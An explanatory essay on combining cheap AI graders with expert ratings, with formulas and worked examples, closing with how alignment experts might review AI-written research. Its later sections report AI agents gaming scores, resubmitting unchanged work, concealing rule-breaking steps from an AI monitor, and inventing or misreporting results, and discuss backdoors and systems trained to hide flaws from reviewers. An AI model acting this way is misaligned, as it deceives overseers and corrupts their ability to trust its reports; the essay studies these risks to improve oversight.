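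Another remedy is to collect an overall judgement alongside the checklist. In EuroExec, the two correlated at 0.69. Some of the difference is probably noise, but some may come from qualities that the checklist missed. If an answer meets nearly every requirement and still ranks last, there is good reason to ask the expert what is missing from the list.

Graders also have trouble with information that an answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Two generations of the same model family rated the severity of 171 omissions and agreed little beyond chance (kappa 0.177). Of 52 omissions that one model gave a milder rating, the other rated 37 critical.

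Written definitions of each rating level helped. In a small comparison involving clinicians, 25 of 32 ratings matched exactly and none differed by more than one level. The definitions also made the models' ratings more severe, so scores with and without them aren't comparable.

### Errors hidden by the average

Suppose 90% of a rubric's decisions are easy and a grader gets 97% of those right, but it gets only half of the hard 10% right. Its overall accuracy is still 92.3%. A random check of 200 decisions would include about 20 hard ones, so the estimate of the grader's accuracy on the cases that need expert judgement would have a margin of error of 22 percentage points. Checking 100 hard and 100 easy decisions would cut that margin to 10 points for the same expert time.

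Splitting the results by type of work is a simple start. If Shi and colleagues had tested only case analysis, they could have chosen GPT-5.1 and missed its weak correlation with the experts on consultations. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* also reported its grader's results by task, language and kind of criterion. The lowest agreement, 91.1%, was in Chinese, for combining information from different sources.

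Finding the hard cases within each type is more difficult. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed more on whether answers were correct (alpha of 0.598) than on how difficult the questions were (0.208). Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict where HealthBench's physicians would disagree, using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing.

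Experts' actual disagreements are a better guide. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, though this is partly a result of the calculation, since a pass rate near 50% requires some disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting a grader's results separately for cases where experts agreed and cases where they disagreed. At least two experts must then grade each case in the sample and discuss some of the disagreements, so a project may have to check fewer cases in exchange for learning how its grader does on the hard ones.

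## How should cheap and expert ratings be combined?

Correcting Claude's grades for 82 MRI reports, using the 18 that radiologists had also graded, raised the average from 68.8% to about 85%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average from many cheap ratings and a few expert ones.

### Correcting an average

The method has four steps:

1. A cheap grader rates every case.
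2. Experts rate some of the same cases, drawn at random.
3. The project works out the average gap between the two ratings on those cases.
4. It adds that gap to the cheap grader's average for all the other cases.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give a formula equivalent to this one, where H is the expert's rating of a case and G is the cheap one:

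estimate = average of G over the N cases with only a cheap rating + average of (H − G) over the n cases with both

Suppose a hospital has 10,200 answers from a chatbot, and doctors mark a random 200 as acceptable or not. A model grader accepts 70% of the other 10,000. It accepts 144 of the 200, and the doctors accept 124, so its acceptance rate on that sample is 10 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting 10 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

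The doctors' marks alone would have given 62%. The grader accepted 72% of the 200 in the random sample but only 70% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier. The correction adjusts for this difference.

A lenient grader doesn't bias the result, because its average error appears in both parts of the formula and cancels out. But the doctors must grade a random sample of cases, because the gap between their ratings and the grader's may be much larger on odd-looking answers than on the rest. Any mistakes the doctors share also carry over into the estimate.

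The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and the doctors disagree. Suppose the grader accepted 26 answers that the doctors rejected, and rejected 6 that the doctors accepted. The standard error is then 2.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the doctors' marks alone. Without the grader, the doctors would have had to mark about 305 answers to get the same precision.

If the cheap and expert ratings had disagreed on 60 answers, with the same average gap, the correction would have made the estimate less precise. Taking a weighted average of the corrected and expert-only estimates avoids this problem. With the original 32 disagreements, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 70%. That moves the estimate to 60.6% and makes it as precise as if doctors had marked about 350 answers instead of 200. With the best weight, cheap ratings never reduce precision, but a project has to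 estimate that weight from its few expert ratings.

### How many cases should the experts rate?

Money spent on experts leaves less for rating additional cases. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the share p of cases that experts should rate to get the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

p = √[(c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)]

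- c_g is the price of a cheap rating, which every case gets.
- c_h is the price of an expert rating.
- MSE is the average squared difference between the cheap rating and the expert's.
- Var(H) is the variance of the expert ratings, which measures how much they differ from case to case.

A grader who gave every case the experts' average rating, without looking at the case, would have an MSE equal to Var(H). Comparing the cheap grader's MSE with Var(H) therefore shows how informative the cheap ratings are.

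Suppose a cheap rating costs $1, an expert rating costs $100 and the budget is $10,000, which would buy 100 expert ratings if spent on nothing else. The table shows the best way to split the budget between cheap and expert ratings for graders of different quality. The last column gives the expected squared error of the estimate as a fraction of the expected squared error with 100 expert ratings alone.

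| MSE as a share of Var(H) | Best expert share (p) | Cases rated cheaply | Cases rated by experts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 2,308 | 77 | 17% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 1,325 | 87 | 40% |
| 60% | 12.2% | 755 | 92 | 70% |
| 90% | 30.0% | 323 | 97 | 96% |

With an MSE of 30%, squared error falls to 40% of its original value, so a typical error of 5 percentage points becomes about 3.2. With an MSE of 60%, the typical error only falls to about 4.2. Most of the money goes to experts in every row, even though they rate a small share of the cases.

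A cheaper grader would help little, and at these prices a project would usually gain more from a more accurate one. Even if the grader's ratings were free, the squared error could not fall below 30% in the second row or 60% in the third, because the remaining error comes from the grader's mistakes.

Using experts alone is best when MSE is at least c_h / (c_h + c_g) of Var(H). If the grader costs 1% as much as the expert, the cut-off is 99% of Var(H), so almost any useful grader is worth including. For a medical student who costs half as much as the specialist, it is 67%.

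A grader's MSE as a share of Var(H) depends on both its accuracy and how often experts accept answers. If experts accept half of all answers, Var(H) is 0.25, and a grader that is wrong on 7.5% of them has an MSE of 30% of that. If experts accept 90%, Var(H) is only 0.09, and the same error rate gives 83%. In that case, squared error falls only to 91% of what it is with expert ratings alone. A grader with this error rate can therefore save a lot of expert time on a mediocre chatbot but very little on a good one.

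MSE also penalizes consistent harshness, which is easy to correct. Raising all of Claude's grades by 16 points would lower its MSE without making it any better at telling good reports from bad ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise recalibrated the cheap scores in their tests, using a separate set of comparisons or the first expert-rated cases.

A project won't know its grader's MSE in advance, but a rough estimate is good enough for the formula. In the 30% row, choosing half or twice the best share raises the squared error by only about 6%. However, the formula assumes that more cases are always available. A hospital with only 82 reports can instead have the grader rate them all and spend the rest of the money on radiologists.

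### Sending experts the doubtful cases

Cheap graders usually make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others, and expert ratings are more useful on the kinds where mistakes are more common. Active learning uses the same idea to choose training cases, but the aim here is to estimate an average precisely.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of sending a case to an expert should be proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it. Cases above a certain level of doubt always go to the expert. Each case then contributes

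G + (H − G) / π

if an expert rated it, and G if not, where π is the chance it had of going to the expert. A correction to a case with a 10% chance therefore counts ten times.

Suppose the grader is wrong on 4% of routine answers, which make up 80% of the total, and on 36% of difficult ones. The square roots of 0.04 and 0.36 are 0.2 and 0.6, so a difficult answer should be three times as likely to go to an expert as a routine one. At the prices above, and with experts accepting half of all answers, it is best to send about 5% of routine answers and 16% of difficult ones to an expert. Squared error then falls to 41% of the expert-only figure, compared with 52% if every answer is equally likely to go to an expert.

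Every answer should have some chance of being sent to an expert, including the routine ones. If experts rate only the difficult answers, and the grader wrongly accepts 4% of the routine answers that make up 80% of the total, the estimate will be 3.2 points too high (4% of 80%). No number of expert ratings on difficult answers would correct that error. The chance of selection shouldn't be tiny either. If an answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection, its correction counts a thousand times when it is selected, which can swing the whole estimate.

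Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on real data. In one test, they used 1,073 comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena to estimate how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1. The rule that favours doubtful cases needed about 40% of the expert-only budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. Most projects lack the advantages of this test. Its "expert" was a majority vote of ten judgements by a larger language model, and other comparisons on the same site had already shown how reliable the cheap grader was.

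Without earlier data, the team had the expert rate all of the first 200 cases and used those ratings to set each rule. Both rules still beat expert-only rating, though by a smaller margin. But 200 expert ratings already bring the typical error on a yes-or-no question down to 3.5 points or less. A project that would be satisfied with 5 points needs at most 100 expert ratings and should buy only those.

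Favouring the cases the cheap grader was unsure about often worked little better than sending experts a fixed share at random. The two rules performed almost equally in a test that used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a document. The grader's stated doubt hardly varied between cases and poorly predicted its actual mistakes. A team that doesn't know where its grader fails can start with a fixed random share and still get much of the benefit.

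### When the grader is no better than the model

People often want to use cheap graders on the newest models, which may be better than the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show that raw grades can then rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the 80 right and 10 more. The grader marks a model wrong when it corrects one of the grader's mistakes and right when it repeats one, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is better.

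Expert ratings can correct this, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the share of them the grader can replace is limited by ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. For yes-or-no verdicts and random sampling, no method that is right on average can make n expert ratings worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) expert ratings used alone, however many cheap ratings it adds. The grader can therefore replace at most a share ρ² of the expert ratings.

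They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Such a grader can at most halve the number of expert ratings needed.

Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader also judges 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The table shows three ways the grader's 100 mistakes could be distributed among the model's answers.

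| Grader's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Most that 200 expert ratings can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 good answers | 0.44 | 360 |
| Rejects 50 good answers and accepts 50 bad ones | 0.20 | 249 |
| Accepts all 100 bad answers | 0 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the experts 90% of the time in every row, but in the last row it accepts everything and so provides no information. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a grader will save expert time.

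In practice, the savings are often smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues used real verdicts to calculate the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the grader never doubled the value of the expert ratings, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. GPT-4 fell short of doubling it even when grading Llama 3 70B, which is somewhat weaker than GPT-4. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of yes or no helped a little. These models are old, but the proof of the limit doesn't depend on which models are involved.

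The limit is looser when the grader is better than the model. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, adding its ratings can make a set of expert ratings as useful as up to four times as many expert ratings alone. The same holds when students or crowd workers stand in for specialists. The limit also doesn't apply when a task is easier to check than to do. A good rubric may make checking easier, since the grader doesn't need to be able to write the answer itself.

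The proof also doesn't rule out methods that accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the share of failures the grader flags and the share of good answers it flags by mistake. If a grader flags 90% of failures, 10% of good answers and 26% of all answers, the failure rate must be 20% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%).

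With few expert ratings, these two properties are uncertain, so Shen and colleagues restrict each one to a range based on the expert-rated cases. If experts found ten failures and the grader had flagged nine of them, the method only considers values between about 71% and 94% for the share of failures the grader flags. This prevents implausible estimates but introduces bias if the true value lies outside the range.

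The gains are modest. The basic version reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, and a version that treats confident and doubtful verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both versions helped most when there were few expert ratings, which is also when a bias would be hardest to notice.

### Translating scores from one scale to another

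A cheap grader's 80 out of 100 may correspond to an expert's 62. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use the expert-rated cases to learn how to convert cheap scores into predicted expert scores. They fit a curve in which a higher cheap score never predicts a lower expert score, and they can also account for the answer's length because graders tend to favour long answers. They then convert every cheap score and correct the average for any remaining gap between the converted and expert scores.

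Their square-root rule divides the budget between cheap scores and expert labels. The estimate has two sources of error. One comes from having scored only a sample of cases, and it shrinks as the number of cheap scores, n, grows. The other comes from an uncertain translation and shrinks as the number of expert labels, m, grows. The total error is smallest when

m / n = (σ_cal / σ_eval) × √(c_S / c_Y)

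Here c_S and c_Y are the prices of a cheap score and an expert label, and σ_cal and σ_eval measure the translation error and the sampling error. Because of the square root, if expert labels become four times as expensive, the share of cases that experts label should halve.

In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, an expert label cost 16 times as much as a cheap score. When experts labelled 5% of the cases, uncertainty in translating cheap scores into expert ratings caused about 90% of the variance, nine times as much as sampling did. So (σ_cal / σ_eval)² is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and σ_cal / σ_eval is about 0.67. Multiplying by √(1/16), or 0.25, gives a best expert share of about 17%. Raising the expert share from 5% to 17% at the same total cost would cut the variance by about a quarter.

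Still, 5% was enough to rank the five systems in the benchmark, with 99% of pairs in the right order. This test was easier than it sounds because one system had instructions to confuse and mislead users. The "expert" was again a language model, GPT-5, so the result shows how well a small model's scores can predict a large model's.

A translation learned from an ordinary assistant worked for three of the other systems, but it rated the deliberately unhelpful one 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were the same, but the translation had not been fitted to answers of that kind. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend having experts rate a small sample of each new system's answers, and not reporting a score if the translation fails on that sample. Without any correction, 95% confidence intervals based on the cheap scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of the experiment.

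### A sound average of unsound ratings

These methods correct the average but leave many individual ratings wrong. The hospital's estimate of 60% may be accurate, but the grader was wrong on 32 of the 200 answers that doctors checked and is probably wrong on about 1,600 of the other 10,000.

The average can also be right while the averages for particular groups are wrong. If a grader is 10 points too generous to long answers and 10 points too harsh on short ones, and the two are equally common, the average gap is zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the cases into tenths and checking the gap in each. Each tenth contains only a tenth of the expert labels, so this check can detect only large errors.

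A corrected average may be all a hospital needs to choose between two chatbots. But even with that correction, the grader's acceptance of an answer doesn't make it safe to show a patient. The corrected average isn't enough for training either, because a model learns from each label separately.

### Buying labels for training

A project buying training labels has to decide how many should be cheap and how many expert. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice with expert labels at $1 and cheap ones at $0.10. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama 3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the expert ones. They used five sets of questions, converted to yes-or-no form, on subjects such as science and everyday social situations.

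The best purchase depended on the budget:

- up to $64: cheap labels only
- $256 to $512: a mixture
- $1,024 or more: expert labels only

When the budget is very small, even cheap labels are too few to teach the model the task, and ten of them help more than one expert label. Once the model has learned what it can from cheap labels, expert labels help more per dollar. When the project can afford enough expert labels for the whole job, cheap labels no longer help.

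The boundaries are approximate. A separate comparison on three of the tasks gave these results, with the spending shares worked out from the best mix of labels:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels | Cheap labels, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

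With a budget of $257, the best mixture split the money about evenly between cheap and expert labels. With $1,025, almost all the money went to expert labels, but the best mixture still included some cheap ones.

The dollar here is a unit equal to the price of one expert label, but real expert labels cost far more. If each cost $200, roughly what OpenAI paid for an answer to an advanced science question, and cheap labels still cost a tenth as much, the $256 budget would become about $51,000 and the $1,024 budget about $205,000.

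Stronger models need fewer labels. On another test, Llama 3 70B learned most of what it could with 256 to 1,024 expert labels, while the 8B model did so less reliably. GPT-4o mini did well with as few as 10. If this trend holds, using expert labels alone should become the best option at much smaller budgets for current models. This fits the earlier finding in *Weaker Than You Think* that training directly on a small clean set can match elaborate methods for learning from cheap labels.

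Simple additions also helped at a fixed budget. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Choosing the most uncertain cases for expert labelling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, although a difference that small could be chance. This method also meant that the experts could not start until the first round of training finished.

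The price of the cheap labels excludes the cost of the correct labels used to train the small model that produced them. That model first trained on 8,000 correct labels per task, which at $1 per label would cost more than the largest budget in the table. A hospital would have to pay this cost unless it already had a grader.

The tasks also had known answers and only two options each, and the models are now old. Mallen and Belrose warn that their results may not apply to open-ended writing or to practical problems that human experts find hard. They did not test whether the same mixtures work when a model must be right more than 99% of the time, where expert labels might matter more for settling borderline cases.

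## How should alignment experts' rating time be rationed?

Mallen and Belrose used questions with two possible answers and a known right one, but questions in alignment research rarely have either. A typical report might describe an experiment in which an AI agent trained a model to lie less often, and conclude that the method would also work on larger models. An expert has to decide whether the experiment was sound, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the result matters.

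An AI system can write such reports much faster than the few qualified experts can read them, whether their ratings are used to test the system or to train it. How far the lessons from medicine and law apply depends on whether a later result can show who was right, how long a rating takes, whether experts miss the same flaws, whether a report can be split into parts, and whether the ratings are used to train the system.

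### Can a later result show who was right?

Lawyers who classify contract clauses have no equivalent of a biopsy to show who was right, but a misclassified clause usually affects only one contract. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the error. Researchers can't safely test such a system by letting it cause serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system itself.

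Some alignment research is easier to check than this suggests. In an essay from 2025, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- "Number-go-up" research tries to improve a measurement, such as how often a model lies on a test.
- Normal science, such as biology, relies on experiments and sometimes on mathematics.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy, leaves people to judge an argument mostly by thinking about it.

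Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments or proofs can check, because people have a good record of evaluating it. He says AI systems could do a huge amount of this research, including developing better ways to evaluate other kinds. He worries more about conceptual research, which people have a much weaker record of agreeing on. Alignment is also a young field with few experts to give feedback, and they disagree about which existing work is good.

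Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how far measurement can replace ratings. (This is a different Chen from the one who compared single and repeated labels.) They had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them and received scores on three to five public tests. The team kept one more test hidden.

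On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The team also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. In this arrangement, people choose or build the tests but don't have to rate each method.

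When no good test exists, a project can sometimes get better evidence by carrying out the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea for a study of language models, spending 103 hours on average. Experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and other experts scored the finished projects. The table shows the average overall score at each stage, on a scale of 1 to 10, and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

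| Source of idea | Score before | Score after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from people | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| 24 from an AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI's ideas scored higher before anyone had tried them, but lost that lead afterwards. An idea's first score was also a poor predictor of its second. These correlations are uncertain because, with only 19 ideas, the true correlation could be almost 0.6, and noise in the scores would make any real link look weaker. The second scores were still opinions, although those reviewers had seen experimental results. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting a model.

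Even so, the study is a good reason to spend experts' time on finished experiments instead of proposals. Carrying out one idea took about as long as 118 reviews, so a project that had to pay people to do this could afford to test only a few ideas. AI agents may make the testing much cheaper.

### How long does a rating take?

A radiologist may need two minutes for a chest X-ray, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that grading AI-written research in depth took days. They gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 of model use to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written the original paper to grade the result. They did this for two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data.

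The authors rejected both results, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on promising ideas too early. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. But the faults were basic, and a second run of one question with a different model had many of the same problems.

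The table shows how many reviews fit in 100 expert hours, and the standard error of a pass rate near 50% if experts read randomly chosen reports. The last two times are assumptions.

| Type of review | Hours each | Reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-page paper, as in Si and colleagues | 0.9 | 114 | 0.05 |
| Short research report | 2 | 50 | 0.07 |
| Two working days on one paper | 16 | 6 | 0.20 |

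Experts can learn a lot about why a system fails from six close examinations, but almost nothing about how often it fails. A project probably needs both long reviews and a larger number of short ones, with the long ones reserved for research that will affect an important decision.

It can also keep weak reports away from the experts. Kirgis and colleagues judged the papers from their pilot runs too poor to send to the original authors. Both final papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have detected immediately.

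### Is research easier to check than to produce?

If research is easier to check than to do, a few experts could supervise a lot of AI research. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's plan at the time, argues that it is. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike also claims that checking is easier for academic research, including alignment research.

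The essay's best argument is that human researchers, too, need experts to be able to recognise good alignment research. If experts couldn't, someone who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. I find this a persuasive reason to collect expert ratings, but it doesn't show how accurate those ratings are.

The 77% agreement is also only about 12 percentage points above chance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Together, the two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees that each accepted 23% at random would agree 65% of the time, so the kappa is only about 0.35, close to the 0.36 among HealthBench's physicians.

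A fairly accurate reviewer can also approve many bad reports when most of the reports are flawed, just as half of the tumour flags from a 90% accurate model were wrong when few scans showed a tumour. A system that can write reports with little effort can easily produce a batch that is mostly flawed.

Carlsmith points out that reviewers usually know something about how human research was produced, and can often assume that a colleague is trying to do good work. They have less reason to assume this about an AI. He compares the problem to a detailed alibi, which is convincing partly because most suspects couldn't invent one. A suspect who was good enough at inventing details could fool the police with a false alibi.

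The OpenAI essay concedes that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to check. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will miss it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes that many scientific hypotheses are also harder to verify than to propose, but that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition.

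Checking a result is probably much easier than producing it when an expert can have the experiment rerun, but the difference is probably smaller when the conclusion depends on a long argument. A project should therefore use tests for whatever they can settle, and give experts the reports whose conclusions go beyond what was measured.

### Do experts miss the same flaws?

Retina specialists missed some of the same signs of disease until they discussed the images. Alignment experts may share more of their errors than retina specialists do, because the field is small and many of its members have learned from the same papers, but nobody seems to have measured this.

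Bowkis and colleagues describe how shared assumptions could mislead reviewers even when each report looks sound. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in 10 million. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong together 20% of the time. Reading an eleventh paper based on the theory would not reduce that risk, so the experts' time would be better spent examining the theory itself.

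AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". The name can reveal the test to the evaluated model, which makes its good behaviour less informative. A human researcher probably wouldn't choose that name, so a reviewer might not check for it.

A model grader can complement expert raters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the original authors, including that the data was hand-picked. But they listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical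 validity and too little on novelty.

These results favour using AI reviews as a list of possible faults and leaving the verdict to an expert. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

A project can also estimate how many errors its experts miss by planting some. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them. If experts found 12 of 20 planted errors, they would be missing about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Planted errors only cover the kinds of mistake someone thought of, so the real miss rate could be higher.

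### Can a report be split into parts?

Medical annotation projects save specialists' time by giving the simpler parts of a task to someone else. Some of the work of checking a research report doesn't need an alignment expert either. A program can rerun the analysis and compare the results with the numbers in the text, and a research assistant can check that the cited papers exist and support the claims.

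Chen and colleagues automated some of this work. Before any method ran, one AI monitor read its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. Another compared the code with the written description and rejected the method if they differed in an important way. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a main agent told to double-check its helpers caught them inventing or misreporting results in five cases.

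If checks like these reduced an expert's review from 2 hours to 80 minutes, 100 hours would cover 75 reports instead of 50. But the expert would still have to decide whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such questions can remain hard after being split into parts, and that the answers are difficult to combine when their uncertainties are linked. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole report.

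It seems safer for an alignment expert to read the report and write down a provisional verdict before seeing a grader's list of faults. An expert who starts with the list may stop looking for other faults, just as radiologists who see the same draft labels can all accept the same omission.

### A month with 100 expert hours

Suppose an AI system writes 400 short reports a month, and a few experts have 100 hours between them to review the reports. Each review takes 2 hours, so they can do 50. A model grader marks all 400 reports as pass or fail, using a rubric that the experts wrote earlier. One reasonable way to divide the reviews is:

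| Use | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 25 | 50 |
| Reports flagged as doubtful | 15 | 30 |
| Second readings of audited reports | 10 | 20 |

The random audits estimate how many of the reports experts would pass. If the true rate is near 50%, the variance of the experts' verdicts is 0.25, and 25 audits alone give a standard error of √(0.25 / 25), or 0.10. The project can then use the audits to correct the grader's average for the other 375 reports. If the grader's mean squared error (MSE) is 30% of the variance, or 0.075, and it is neither too harsh nor too lenient overall, the standard error becomes

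√(0.075 / 25 + 0.25 / 375) = 0.06

The 95% margin of error falls from about 20 percentage points to 12. Reaching that precision with expert reviews alone would take about 68 audits, or 136 hours.

An MSE of 30% is optimistic, since it means the grader's verdict differs from an expert's on only 7.5% of reports. If the experts agreed with one another no better than the NeurIPS committees did, two of them would disagree on about a third of the reports. Because no grader could predict which expert would do the review, even an ideal grader would then have an MSE of 65% of the variance, and the standard error would fall only to about 0.08. A project has to estimate its own MSE from the first few months of audits.

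The 15 flagged reports are for finding individual mistakes. The project might flag a report if graders from two companies disagree, if the grader passes it but notes a serious fault, or if a wrong pass would do unusual damage. Because these reports aren't a random sample, the project shouldn't average their results with the audit results.

For the second readings, a different expert reviews 10 of the month's 25 audited reports, chosen at random, without seeing the first verdict. If the experts agree on 8 of the 10, their true agreement rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. After six months, 48 agreements out of 60 would narrow the range to 68% to 89%. The project therefore needs several months of second readings to judge how far it can trust its experts' verdicts.

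The plan leaves no time for discussing disagreements. If two or three pairs each need half an hour together, the project should drop one or two of the flagged reviews to make room.

The 25 audits would usually miss a dangerous mistake that occurs in only 4 of the 400 reports, so the flagging rules have to catch it. Each case an expert finds by accident is a reason to improve the rules.

### When the system trains on the ratings

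An AI system trained on ratings changes its reports towards whatever passes review, whereas a tumour doesn't change in response to how a radiologist reads the scan, and the emails in a lawsuit already exist when the review begins. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, but they do not measure this effect.

Chen and colleagues monitored AI agents that search for high scores and detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or concealed a rule-breaking step from the AI monitor.

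Resubmitting a flawed report would also help it get past human reviewers. If the report has a 20% chance of passing each review, and the reviews are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The project should therefore keep the first verdict when a report is resubmitted unchanged, or average all the verdicts.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to deceive the reviewers in their runs, and the agents often replaced attractive claims with negative results. But those agents weren't trained on the reviews, and such training might have changed what they learned to write.

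Suppose the system in the monthly plan trains on the model grader's verdicts for several months, and its reports improve a lot by the grader's standards but only a little by the experts'. The invented figures below show how this would affect the estimates.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the grader passes, of 400 | 200 | 360 |
| Reports experts would pass | 200 | 220 |
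| Flawed reports the grader passes | 15 | 148 |
| Sound reports the grader rejects | 15 | 8 |
| Standard error, 25 audits alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error, audits and grader | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Before training, the grader and the experts pass the same number of reports, so the grader's pass rate needs no correction. After training, the grader passes more reports than before, and if the project still applies no correction, it will report a pass rate of 90% when the experts would pass only 55%. New audits remove this bias on average, but the 400 model grades no longer make the estimate more precise.

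The audits would reveal such a large change quickly. On average, 25 audits would include about nine flawed reports that the grader had passed, compared with one before training. A smaller change could go unnoticed. If the number of flawed passes rose from 15 to 40, the audits would find two or three on average, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The project should compare results over several months and lower its trust in the grader if the gap keeps growing.

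Expert audits can't detect flaws that the experts miss. If the system learns to write reports with those flaws, every figure in the monthly plan could improve while the research gets worse. The experts will pass more reports and agree with one another more often, and the grader will seem to need less correction.

As a precaution, researchers can keep some experts' ratings out of training and use them only for testing, much as Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden. This works only if the reserved experts notice different flaws from the experts used for training, so they should preferably come from another research group or use different methods. That may be hard to arrange with only a handful of experts. Planted errors and repeated experiments depend less on who does the reviewing.

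### Which of these rules have evidence behind them?

The table gives the best evidence for each rule. Rules tested in medicine or law may not work for alignment research.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Use several measurements instead of ratings where possible, and keep one hidden | Tested on AI research by Chen and colleagues |
| Rate finished experiments instead of proposals | Tested on AI research by Si and colleagues, for small studies |
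| Audit a random sample, including reports that passed | Tested in medicine and law |
| Send flagged cases to experts | Tested in medicine |
| Have a second expert read some cases independently | Tested in medicine |
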